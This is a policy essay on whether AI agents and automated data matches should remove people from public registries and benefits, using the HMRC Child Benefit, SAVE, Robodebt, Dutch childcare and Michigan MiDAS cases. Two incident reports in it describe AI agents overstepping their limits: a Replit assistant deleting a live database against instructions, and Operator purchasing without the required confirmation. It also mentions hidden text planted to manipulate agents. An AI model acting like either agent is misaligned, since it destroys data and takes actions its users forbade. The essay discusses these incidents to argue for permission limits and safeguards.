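A registry also needs to know whether an agent would give the same file the same result twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service with refunds and cancellations. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency remained low in all the models, although accuracy had risen substantially over two years of releases. Newer models broke rules less often. The customer-service results cover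 26 of that benchmark's 50 tasks, because other researchers had found mistakes in the rest.

Benchmark scores can miss differences in what an agent writes to a record. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models identical medical-record tasks five times each. At a setting that allows some randomness, the larger model's set of orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything, and in 28 of them the recorded code, dose or test differed. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark gave every run the same failing mark. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how often leading agents vary, but an office testing any agent should compare the entries as well as the scores.

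The closest test to benefits work is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which has 459 scenarios about SNAP. In October the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93 per cent. The test measures advice to claimants, not decisions on complete case files, but it does show how much follow-up questions help. In an earlier round, models averaged 28.2 per cent without help, 32.7 per cent with web search and 52.7 per cent when they could ask follow-up questions. An agent that clears a backlog without contacting anyone would not have that help. Questions on denials, terminations and immigration status had some of the lowest averages, between 41 and 53 per cent, though there were only three to six questions on each.

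Newer models do not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63 per cent on the same test, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so an office should repeat its own tests before every change of model. It should also test how the model responds when the same facts are worded differently. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models' answers vary with how a person writes. Its questions included some about eligibility for 50 American benefits, with all the relevant facts supplied.

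Agents have also caused damage outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's required confirmation. Neither incident involved a public register, but both agents had enough access to do things they were not supposed to do.

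### The case for using agents

An agent may still make fewer mistakes than the office that uses it. American states made nearly half of their food-assistance denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice, according to *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). During the pandemic, state unemployment offices received up to 33 times their normal number of claims, and for much of 2020 more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should measure whether staff or software poses the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone. That seems right, because comparing an agent with a perfect clerk would not protect anyone from the errors clerks already make.

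An agent could also do work that a busy clerk would skip. It could read the resident's whole file, find last month's payslip from the bakery and notice that her daughter attends a local school. It could then contact her by phone and email, in her own language, before anyone considered removing her. A fixed rule would have closed her entry after 60 days.

There is some evidence that leading models can do this kind of work. In *PatientAgentBench*, the strongest medical agents passed on clinical safety in 97 to 99 per cent of conversations, partly by catching risks in the patient's record, such as asthma in someone asking for a beta-blocker. Three leading models correctly answered all 43 of Simpson and colleagues' scenarios on the English-language requirement in British immigration law. Models are also improving fast. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*,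 Guarino tested about 45 models on a difficult SNAP question and found marked improvement over time.

Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, health-policy researchers at Stanford, apply this argument to the new Medicaid checks. According to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026), they think AI could use structured, reliable data to approve large numbers of eligible people and could extract facts from messy documents, which would free staff for harder cases. They see more risk in letting AI make subjective judgements, such as whether someone is "medically frail".

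These are good reasons to let agents do casework but much weaker reasons to let them remove people, because agents can find evidence, reach people and approve them quickly without the power to take away anyone's status or benefits.

### Whether agents should be freer to grant than to remove

An agent should generally have more freedom to grant or renew a status than to end one. The office can review a wrongful grant later, but a wrongful removal may go unnoticed and harm the person before anyone reviews it.

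The main objection is that wrongful grants waste money and damage trust. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that about $100 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11 per cent of the total, went to fraud. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, says in *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* that states will also soon have to pay for SNAP payment errors, which are largely unintentional. Mello and Nagireddy expect states using predictive AI to have to choose between wrongly removing people from Medicaid and risking federal penalties for keeping ineligible people enrolled. If an agent approves claims by itself, organised fraudsters can find one weakness and exploit it thousands of times. Correcting a wrongful grant of residence means removing someone who may have built a life in the country because of it.

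These costs justify firm limits on grants. An office can cap the amount an agent may award, keep the first award period short, look for bank accounts that appear in many claims and have staff check a random sample. These measures keep the public's loss within a known range. No similar measures limit the loss to the resident, who could lose her job and home through a single wrongful removal.

Some grants take something from another person. If an agent registers a new tenant as the sole occupant of the cousin's flat, it removes the resident from her address. Recording a new guardian for a child may displace the current one. The office should use the dependency table to find everyone a change affects, and treat the change as a removal if any of them would lose a status or benefit.

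### A ladder of permissions

The office can set an agent's powers over removals one step at a time. Each permission below carries more risk than the one before it.

| Permission | What the agent may do | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up records | Only the fields that the task needs |
| Flag | Mark a case for an official to examine | Downstream systems cannot see the flag, and staff can examine every flagged case |
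| Draft | Prepare a decision and a letter | Nothing enters the register, and the draft lists the evidence and any failed searches |
| Hold | Freeze an entry as it stands, while rights and payments continue | The hold ends by itself after, say, ten working days |
| Suspend | Stop a status or payment temporarily | A named official must approve each case first |
| Remove | End a status or benefit | An official decides, and a simple program makes the change |

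Reading records cannot end anyone's status, but it can expose private information, and each extra document an agent opens could contain text planted to manipulate it. The agent's final answer does not show which documents it opened. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) therefore put traceable markers in synthetic patient records and compared what agents retrieved with what appeared in their answers.

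A flag needs to stay inside the office, or it could have the same effect as the "unverified" label in the Social Security case. A draft also stays inside the office, but it can mislead the official who signs it, so it should list failed searches. An official who reads "no employer found under this spelling" instead of "no employer" knows to search again.

A hold is the most serious action an agent should take alone. It gives an official time to investigate while the resident keeps her job, health cover and child benefit. A hold can still cause harm if it blocks a genuine change of address or a renewal, so it should end automatically, and any permit due to expire during it should stay valid. A suspension is more harmful because an employer who sees an inactive permit has little reason to treat it differently from a cancelled one, even if the registry calls it temporary. The only removal an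 agent might reasonably carry out is one where the person asks to leave the register and confirms the request through a second channel.

The office should enforce these limits through the permissions on the agent's database account. Replit's assistant deleted the data despite instructions forbidding it. If the account cannot write "departed", the agent cannot make that change even if it misreads a rule or follows instructions hidden in white text. A separate program can then make approved changes and check the result. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for medical records that looks for an equivalent entry before writing a new one. If the server's response is unclear, the safeguard checks whether the entry was saved before trying again.

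An office may want to give an agent more permissions as it performs well, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. Showing that an agent is reliable enough to remove people takes a lot of evidence. If the agent makes no errors in n independent test cases, the office can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 1,000 wrongful removals in a million cases. The test cases may also miss a rare exception. An exception that applies to one resident in 5,000 would more likely than not be absent from all 3,000 cases. In a population of a million, it would protect 200 people, and an agent that misread it could wrongly remove them all.

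## Testing a data match before acting on it

Many removals begin with a data match, which compares two sets of records to find the same person in both, or a contradiction between them. For example, a tax office might compare benefit claims with airline records to find parents who have moved abroad. An official, a fixed rule or an AI agent may then treat the result as enough evidence to stop a payment. In 2025 the United Kingdom's tax authority suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 families after a match of this kind, and about 60 per cent of them turned out to be entitled to it. A pilot the year before had given much better results, but officials then changed the process without testing it again.

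### How a gap becomes a fact

The office first chooses identifiers, which are details that appear in both lists and should single out one person, such as a name, a date of birth or an identity number. It then sets a rule for how closely two records must agree. Software links the records that satisfy the rule and searches them for a suspicious pattern, such as a flight out of the country with no flight back within 12 weeks. If the airline records contain no return flight, the software treats that gap as proof that the person has not returned.

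Gaps have many other causes. The registry uses electricity records to find out who lives where, but they list the people who pay the bills, so the resident who rents a room from her cousin is missing. Her tax record may be a year old and omit her job at the bakery. If the bakery misspells her surname, a strict matching rule will miss her payslips, while a looser rule that catches them might also link her to a namesake who really has emigrated.

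Adding a date of birth helps less than one might expect. Among 2,000 women with the same full name, born over a span of 30 years, about 180 pairs would also share a date of birth. A shared identity number would solve most of this problem, but lists that different organisations collect for different purposes often don't have one.

When an office searches for missing return journeys, both strict and loose matching rules can make it look as though someone left and never came back. A strict rule can fail to link a woman to her own flight home, and a loose one can link her to a stranger's flight out. The office therefore has to measure how often the whole process reaches the wrong conclusion about a person.

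### Precision and base rates

The most useful measure is precision, the share of flagged cases in which the suspicion is correct. The rest are wrongful flags. For a search for families who have left the country,

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × w)

where b is the share of all families who have really left, known as the base rate, s is the share of those families that the match finds, and w is the share of the remaining families that it wrongly flags.

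About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit in the UK. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of them have left the country, and that a data match flags 90 per cent of those families and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. (These rates are invented.) The match correctly flags 31,050 of the 34,500 families who have left, and wrongly flags 68,655 of the 6,865,500 who have not. Only about 31 per cent of the flags are correct, because so many more families stayed than left that 1 per cent of those who stayed is about twice the number who left.

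Precision improves if the office starts with a group in which more people have left. If 5 per cent had left, precision would be about 83 per cent. The office can also check a second source, such as recent payslips. If that check cleared four in five of the wrongly flagged families and none of the correctly flagged ones, precision would rise from 31 to 69 per cent. Payslips help because they go missing for different reasons from flight records. A second flight database would help less, since it would probably lack many of the same journeys.

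### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

After a parent first claims Child Benefit, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, may have no further contact with them until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates can go on receiving payments for years. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, fraud and error cost about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2 per cent of spending on the benefit, and emigration was one of the main causes.

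The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had travel data that might identify these families. It warned HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries. The data consist mainly of details that airlines submit before departure, so they include people who booked a flight and never took it. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

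The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, for signs that these people were still working. This cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them, and other checks removed 79. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, immediately suspended their payments and found 61 per cent ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

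The 61 per cent figure may overstate the match's accuracy. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of those it counted as ineligible may have been eligible but missed the letter or given up.

#### What changed after the pilot

Based on these results, a cross-government board recommended wider use in the summer of 2025. At a workshop in May, HMRC staff had already decided to move the PAYE check to the end of each enquiry, after payments had stopped. The experienced staff they had expected were delayed, and temporary staff replaced them. The check required too much judgement from temporary staff about gaps in pay, pensions and overseas employers. The workshop also approved a much longer letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA). HMRC did not tell the board about these changes. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody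 formally assessed the risks.

A third change was accidental. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout data went back five years. The share of claimants flagged stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the match more likely to flag a family over a trip they took before the child was born.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and more than 5,000 a week by late October. As more claimants called, it stopped opening new cases, ran a simpler PAYE check on families whose payments it had already suspended, and let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office compares the outcomes as of April 2026.

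| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | 5 years |
| PAYE check | Before payments stopped | After payments stopped |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

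The pilot's ineligible share is 54 per cent in this table, rather than 61, because it includes the people the PAYE check cleared in advance.

The missing check explains only part of the decline. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 people first, about 49 per cent of the remaining 18,467 would have been ineligible, still well below 61 per cent. HMRC attributes the difference to accepting confirmation by phone, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The longer search period may also have contributed. Because HMRC changed several things at once, nobody can tell from these figures how much each one mattered.

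#### Northern Ireland and the long letter

The match was least accurate in Northern Ireland. A family there could fly out from Belfast, return through Dublin Airport and drive home across an open land border. The Home Office has no data from Dublin, so the family appeared never to have come back. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish families in the rollout were eligible, so precision there was about 10 per cent. If Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot as in the rollout, the pilot included about 127 families there, probably enough for a regional breakdown to reveal the problem. HMRC now excludes Northern Irish families who travelled to Ireland, and says that the remaining Northern Irish families are ineligible about as often as families elsewhere in the UK.

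The new letter made wrongful flags harder to correct. It had 14 pages and 73 questions, and went to everyone who had travelled to an EEA country, whatever their nationality. HMRC had not tested the letter, and believes that most families in the rollout received it. A letter that is hard to answer can also inflate the measured precision of a match if the office counts a failure to reply as proof that a flag was correct.

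#### How many families lost payments wrongly

The National Audit Office said in a press release that "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants" had their payments suspended without warning, but its full report gives the eligible share as 59 per cent, or 14,156 families. The smaller figure probably refers to the 8,829 families HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry. The larger one also includes the 5,327 cleared by the late PAYE check, and is the better measure because those families had lost their payments too. According to Marks, further reviews had raised the number of eligible families to about 14,400 by late July 2026, and about 9,300, or 39 per cent, were ineligible.

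Early counts were misleading because eligible families could often clear themselves quickly, so their cases tended to close first. Only 8 per cent of the closed cases were ineligible in December 2025, but this had risen to 41 per cent by February. Between those two counts, HMRC told Parliament that at least 71 per cent of the suspensions had been wrong, which it later revised to about 60 per cent.

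#### The restart and the savings

HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, opening 50 a week. It again checks PAYE first, and the Home Office now includes ferry and rail journeys. People have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. At first a separate team reviewed the handling of every case. HMRC doubled the pace in late April and had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. In nearly half of the 650 or so it had closed, the claimant was ineligible, a share that may rise as the slower cases finish.

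HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent, but Marks now expects lower savings. The auditors conclude that HMRC should keep trying such methods but manage the risks better. That seems right, since the match found thousands of families who were not entitled to the money. Checking PAYE first would have prevented 5,327 families' suspensions, and waiting for replies would have prevented many of the others.

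To recover some of the lost savings, HMRC is considering a longer search period, with safeguards against flagging absences that ended before a claim began. The search period changed unnoticed in 2025, so the new version needs its own pilot.

HMRC says its staff, not automated decisions, opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. The staff worked slowly enough to limit the damage: more than 14,000 of the 40,537 matches they had received were still waiting when HMRC stopped. An AI agent processing 20 files a minute would have taken about 32 hours to suspend payments to every family that passed the early checks.

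### Citizenship checks on American voter rolls

The United States has matched far more people. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a 40-year-old system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 DHS connected it to Social Security records and encouraged states to upload their entire voter rolls. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government says SAVE has since verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens.

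Many of the errors come from old data. Immigrants often receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the citizenship field in their record may never change. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that SAVE checks this field first and searches other databases if the field indicates a noncitizen. Some of the most accurate information is in DHS's own files, but finding it requires an immigration number, which voter registration forms do not collect. A DHS official said the department had tested the expanded system and deployed it to users within two weeks.

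SAVE flagged 84 voters in Denton County, Texas. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, and election staff had registered them by mistake. Nobody had established the citizenship of the other 58, so the share of correct flags could have been anywhere from 17 to 86 per cent. The county removed those who missed the deadline to prove citizenship, although its elections administrator feared that some were eligible.

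In Travis County, 11 of the 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state agency that issues driving licences. The Washington Times (2026) reports court evidence that the share was a quarter, perhaps because of later checks. The state had not checked the agency's records before sending out its list. A DHS official said it was up to states to decide how to use the results, and the Texas Secretary of State's office said it was not an investigative agency. That left county clerks to do the checking.

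Missouri told its counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. After DHS and the state revised the results, St. Louis County's list of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133.

SAVE does find people who should not be registered, and Texas's Secretary of State called it a "critically important data set" while questioning its accuracy, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). But ineligible voters are so rare that even a tiny error rate matters. The true rate is unknown, but if SAVE wrongly flagged just 2 in every 10,000 citizens, it would produce about 13,000 wrongful flags among 65 million voters, nearly half of all flags.

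In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the expanded system in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), finding that it violated privacy and social security law. A federal judge in Florida then ordered DHS to restore access for four states under an earlier settlement. In September an appeals court refused by two votes to one to pause Sooknanan's ruling. NOTUS's *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database* reports that the court refused because DHS had not properly raised its argument.

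Later that month the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system again for now. The majority objected that the lower court's order prevented inquiries into individual voters. Federal law permits these inquiries even in the 90 days before an election, when it bans systematic removals. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent criticised the majority for ignoring the risk to recently naturalised citizens. The litigation has mainly concerned privacy, procedure and the election calendar, so a state with lawful access to SAVE still has to find out for itself how reliable its flags are.

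### Tests to pass before use

An office should first test the match on people whose situation it already knows, including awkward cases such as people who cancelled a flight, came home by another route, changed their surname or recently became citizens. Clerks in Missouri soon spotted mistakes because they recognised people they had helped register at naturalisation ceremonies. Testing the match on a hundred volunteers from such ceremonies might have exposed the fault before it affected any voter.

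Next, experienced staff should investigate a random sample of real flags, starting with the records the government already holds, while everyone's payments and rights continue. With a sample of 400 flags, the measured precision will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Staff should count people who do not reply as unresolved and report a range, as with the Denton figures. They should wait until nearly all the cases have closed before reporting the result, and officials should decide what precision they require before seeing it.

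The office also needs a separate result for each group that the data may cover badly, such as people who live near a border, naturalised citizens and the self-employed, whom a PAYE check cannot clear. A sample of 400 families drawn in proportion to the UK rollout would include only about 14 from Northern Ireland, so small groups need larger samples of their own. If the match fails for one group, the office should leave that group out until it has fixed the cause.

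A pass applies only to the version tested, so any change to the data, the staff, the time window or the letter calls for a new test. If an AI agent does the checking, a new model or new instructions should count as a change of staff. The software should store the tested settings and block any run that uses different ones, because totals can look normal when the settings are wrong, as they did at HMRC.

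The fresh test can be small, but the office must wait for its results. HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its rollout, which would have been plenty for a test. But it sped up the rollout in mid-September, before it had begun to decide any of those enquiries.

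## Setting the decision rule and the burden of proof

Even an accurate data match only gives an office grounds for suspicion. A decision rule settles which facts justify taking something away, who has to prove them and how much the person loses. Welfare agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all had good reason to look for overpayments, but their rules turned ordinary discrepancies into debts that some people spent years fighting. None of these agencies used an AI agent, and they mostly reclaimed money they had already paid and did not end anyone's legal status. But a registry could make the same mistakes with a residence permit, and a refund would not repair the damage.

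### Robodebt and the invented income

Australia pays working-age benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on the recipient's earnings in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began checking these earnings against yearly income figures from the tax office, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method. Software spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

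Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software averages his A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore wrongly records A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefit, or A$13,000 in total. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the department will claim back A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850. Averaging also understates his pay while he was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because he received no benefit then.

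An average is sure to be right only for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, and many people claim benefits because their income is irregular. The tax figures were accurate, but the department could have matched them all to the right people and still produced false debts.

The rule also shifted the burden of proof from the department to the waiter, who had to show that he had earned nothing while on benefit. The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five or six years earlier, perhaps from a restaurant that had closed. The department had the power to ask employers for payroll records, but that would have taken staff time.

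Charging a penalty also required inferring that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. Internal legal advice seems to have assumed that any debt produced by averaging proved this too. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. According to the same extract, staff had already reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year, which had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. The remaining files would then have contained real overpayments less often, leading to more false debts for every real one.

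#### The legal advice

In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the following March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In early 2017, after heavy press criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman incorrect new advice, which a lawyer had written under pressure, and falsely said that the scheme had changed since 2014. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

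As Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, tribunals kept rejecting averaging in individual appeals, but those decisions did not change the general rule. The government stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method broke social security law. By then Robodebt had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

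The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them, both former officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

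#### The repayments

The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in 2021, said the government had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. That settlement added A$112 million in compensation. It did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and in June 2026 a second judge approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million of this, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

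The company that funded the lawsuit has since gone to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September Parliament passed a bill on how the government treats the payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The plan was to exempt them from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Otherwise the compensation might have counted as income and reduced some people's benefits.

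### The Dutch rule of all or nothing

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, using parents' own estimates, and settled the amount after the year ended. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. After news in 2013 of benefits fraud by an organised group, politicians demanded tougher checks.

From that year the tax authority used a model that scored each application's risk between 0 and 1, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that staff received no explanation for high scores. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which the tax authority could have checked without treating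 foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

The model was used to select families for examination, but the payment rule caused most of the financial harm. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and a mother can prove that she paid €800 of her €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would recognise costs of €9,800, set the benefit at 90 per cent of that, and reclaim €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would reclaim €9,000, fifty times as much. Families with low incomes received the largest benefits, so they had the most to repay, despite being the least able to afford it.

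A separate anti-fraud team acted against whole groups on suspicion. In 2014 it stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had wronged these families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

For years, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, also repeatedly accepted that the law required full recovery. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law allowed the authority to set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had proved. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

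Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress. Her July 2026 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), lists five signs that the authority treated a parent with bias:

- it stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- it demanded too wide a range of documents;
- it ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- it did not ask for more information when something was missing;
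- it refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these faults requires a computer, and an office could use the list to check almost any rule for removing people.

By the end of 2025, the authorities had recognised as victims 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The count covers parents harmed by the authority's handling of childcare benefit, so it does not show how many the risk model selected. The count is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the authority stopped because they had not replied to letters that it later could not prove it had sent. Palmen rejects the report as incorrect and incomplete. She says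 mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered, and that the authority cannot count these parents separately because it never recorded non-response as its own ground. An office that relies on someone's silence therefore needs to keep proof of what it sent and of any reply.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

An overpayment can result from a misunderstanding, an employer's mistake or a lie. Only the lie is fraud, but Michigan's MiDAS system did not distinguish among them. The state could then add a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

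Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits for about six months from September 2013. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him he had been ineligible, had intentionally misled it, and owed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving his protest. That September it finally considered the information he had sent and accepted that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing. It later returned the money.

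In 2017 Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 unemployment fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives separate results for cases that the computer decided alone and cases that it referred to an investigator.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
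|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The table does not prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases the computer referred to them may have differed from the start. Even so, almost half of the findings that investigators had handled were overturned on review.

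The agency says that in most of the reversed cases people had received too much but had not intended to commit fraud. If so, the system was fairly good at finding overpayments but terrible at finding fraud, and testing how well it found overpayments would not have shown how well it found fraud. Other cases involved much the same error as Robodebt's. Employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

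In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, unless another adequate remedy existed. The 4–3 ruling opened the way for about 40,000 workers to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The dissenters argued mainly that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The court allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

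### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

These agencies may just have needed better software, and Amsterdam made a serious attempt to build some. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes how the city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Officials hoped it would lead to fewer investigations and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did.

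The developers chose a model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested it for bias by comparing how often it wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. The developers then changed the weights of cases in the training data, which largely removed the gap.

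In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but in a different way: it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project later that year. A council representing benefit recipients had opposed it from early on, partly because its members did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects.

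The trial shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail on new ones, even when its developers are careful and well advised. It does not prove that a fair and accurate model is impossible, because it involved one model trained on a small set of cases. More data or a newer method might do better. The city deserves credit for running a trial that could fail and acting on the result.

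A better model would also have solved only part of the problem at the Dutch tax authority. Even if the authority had selected families with perfect fairness, it would still have reclaimed €9,000 over a gap of €200, but from a more representative group of parents. Smart Check was less dangerous than the tax authority's system mainly because a flag led staff to investigate and did not by itself take away anyone's benefit.

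### Who has to prove what

An office can reasonably ask applicants to prove that they qualify, since they know most about their own households. But when it wants to remove someone it has already accepted because it believes something has changed, the office should have to prove the change. It should also have to search the government's own records first, and to prove intent separately whenever it alleges fraud.

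The main objection is that some facts are almost impossible for an office to find out. A claimant knows whether they have moved in with a partner, but the office may have only a neighbour's tip. The person should therefore have to answer specific questions about recent facts within their control. To let them answer properly, the office has to tell them what it suspects and why. Michigan's auditors also said the state's unemployment agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

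How sure the office should be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, W the harm from a wrongful removal and L the harm from leaving an ineligible person in place. Removing the person does less expected harm than leaving them in place only if

p × L > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W ÷ (W + L).

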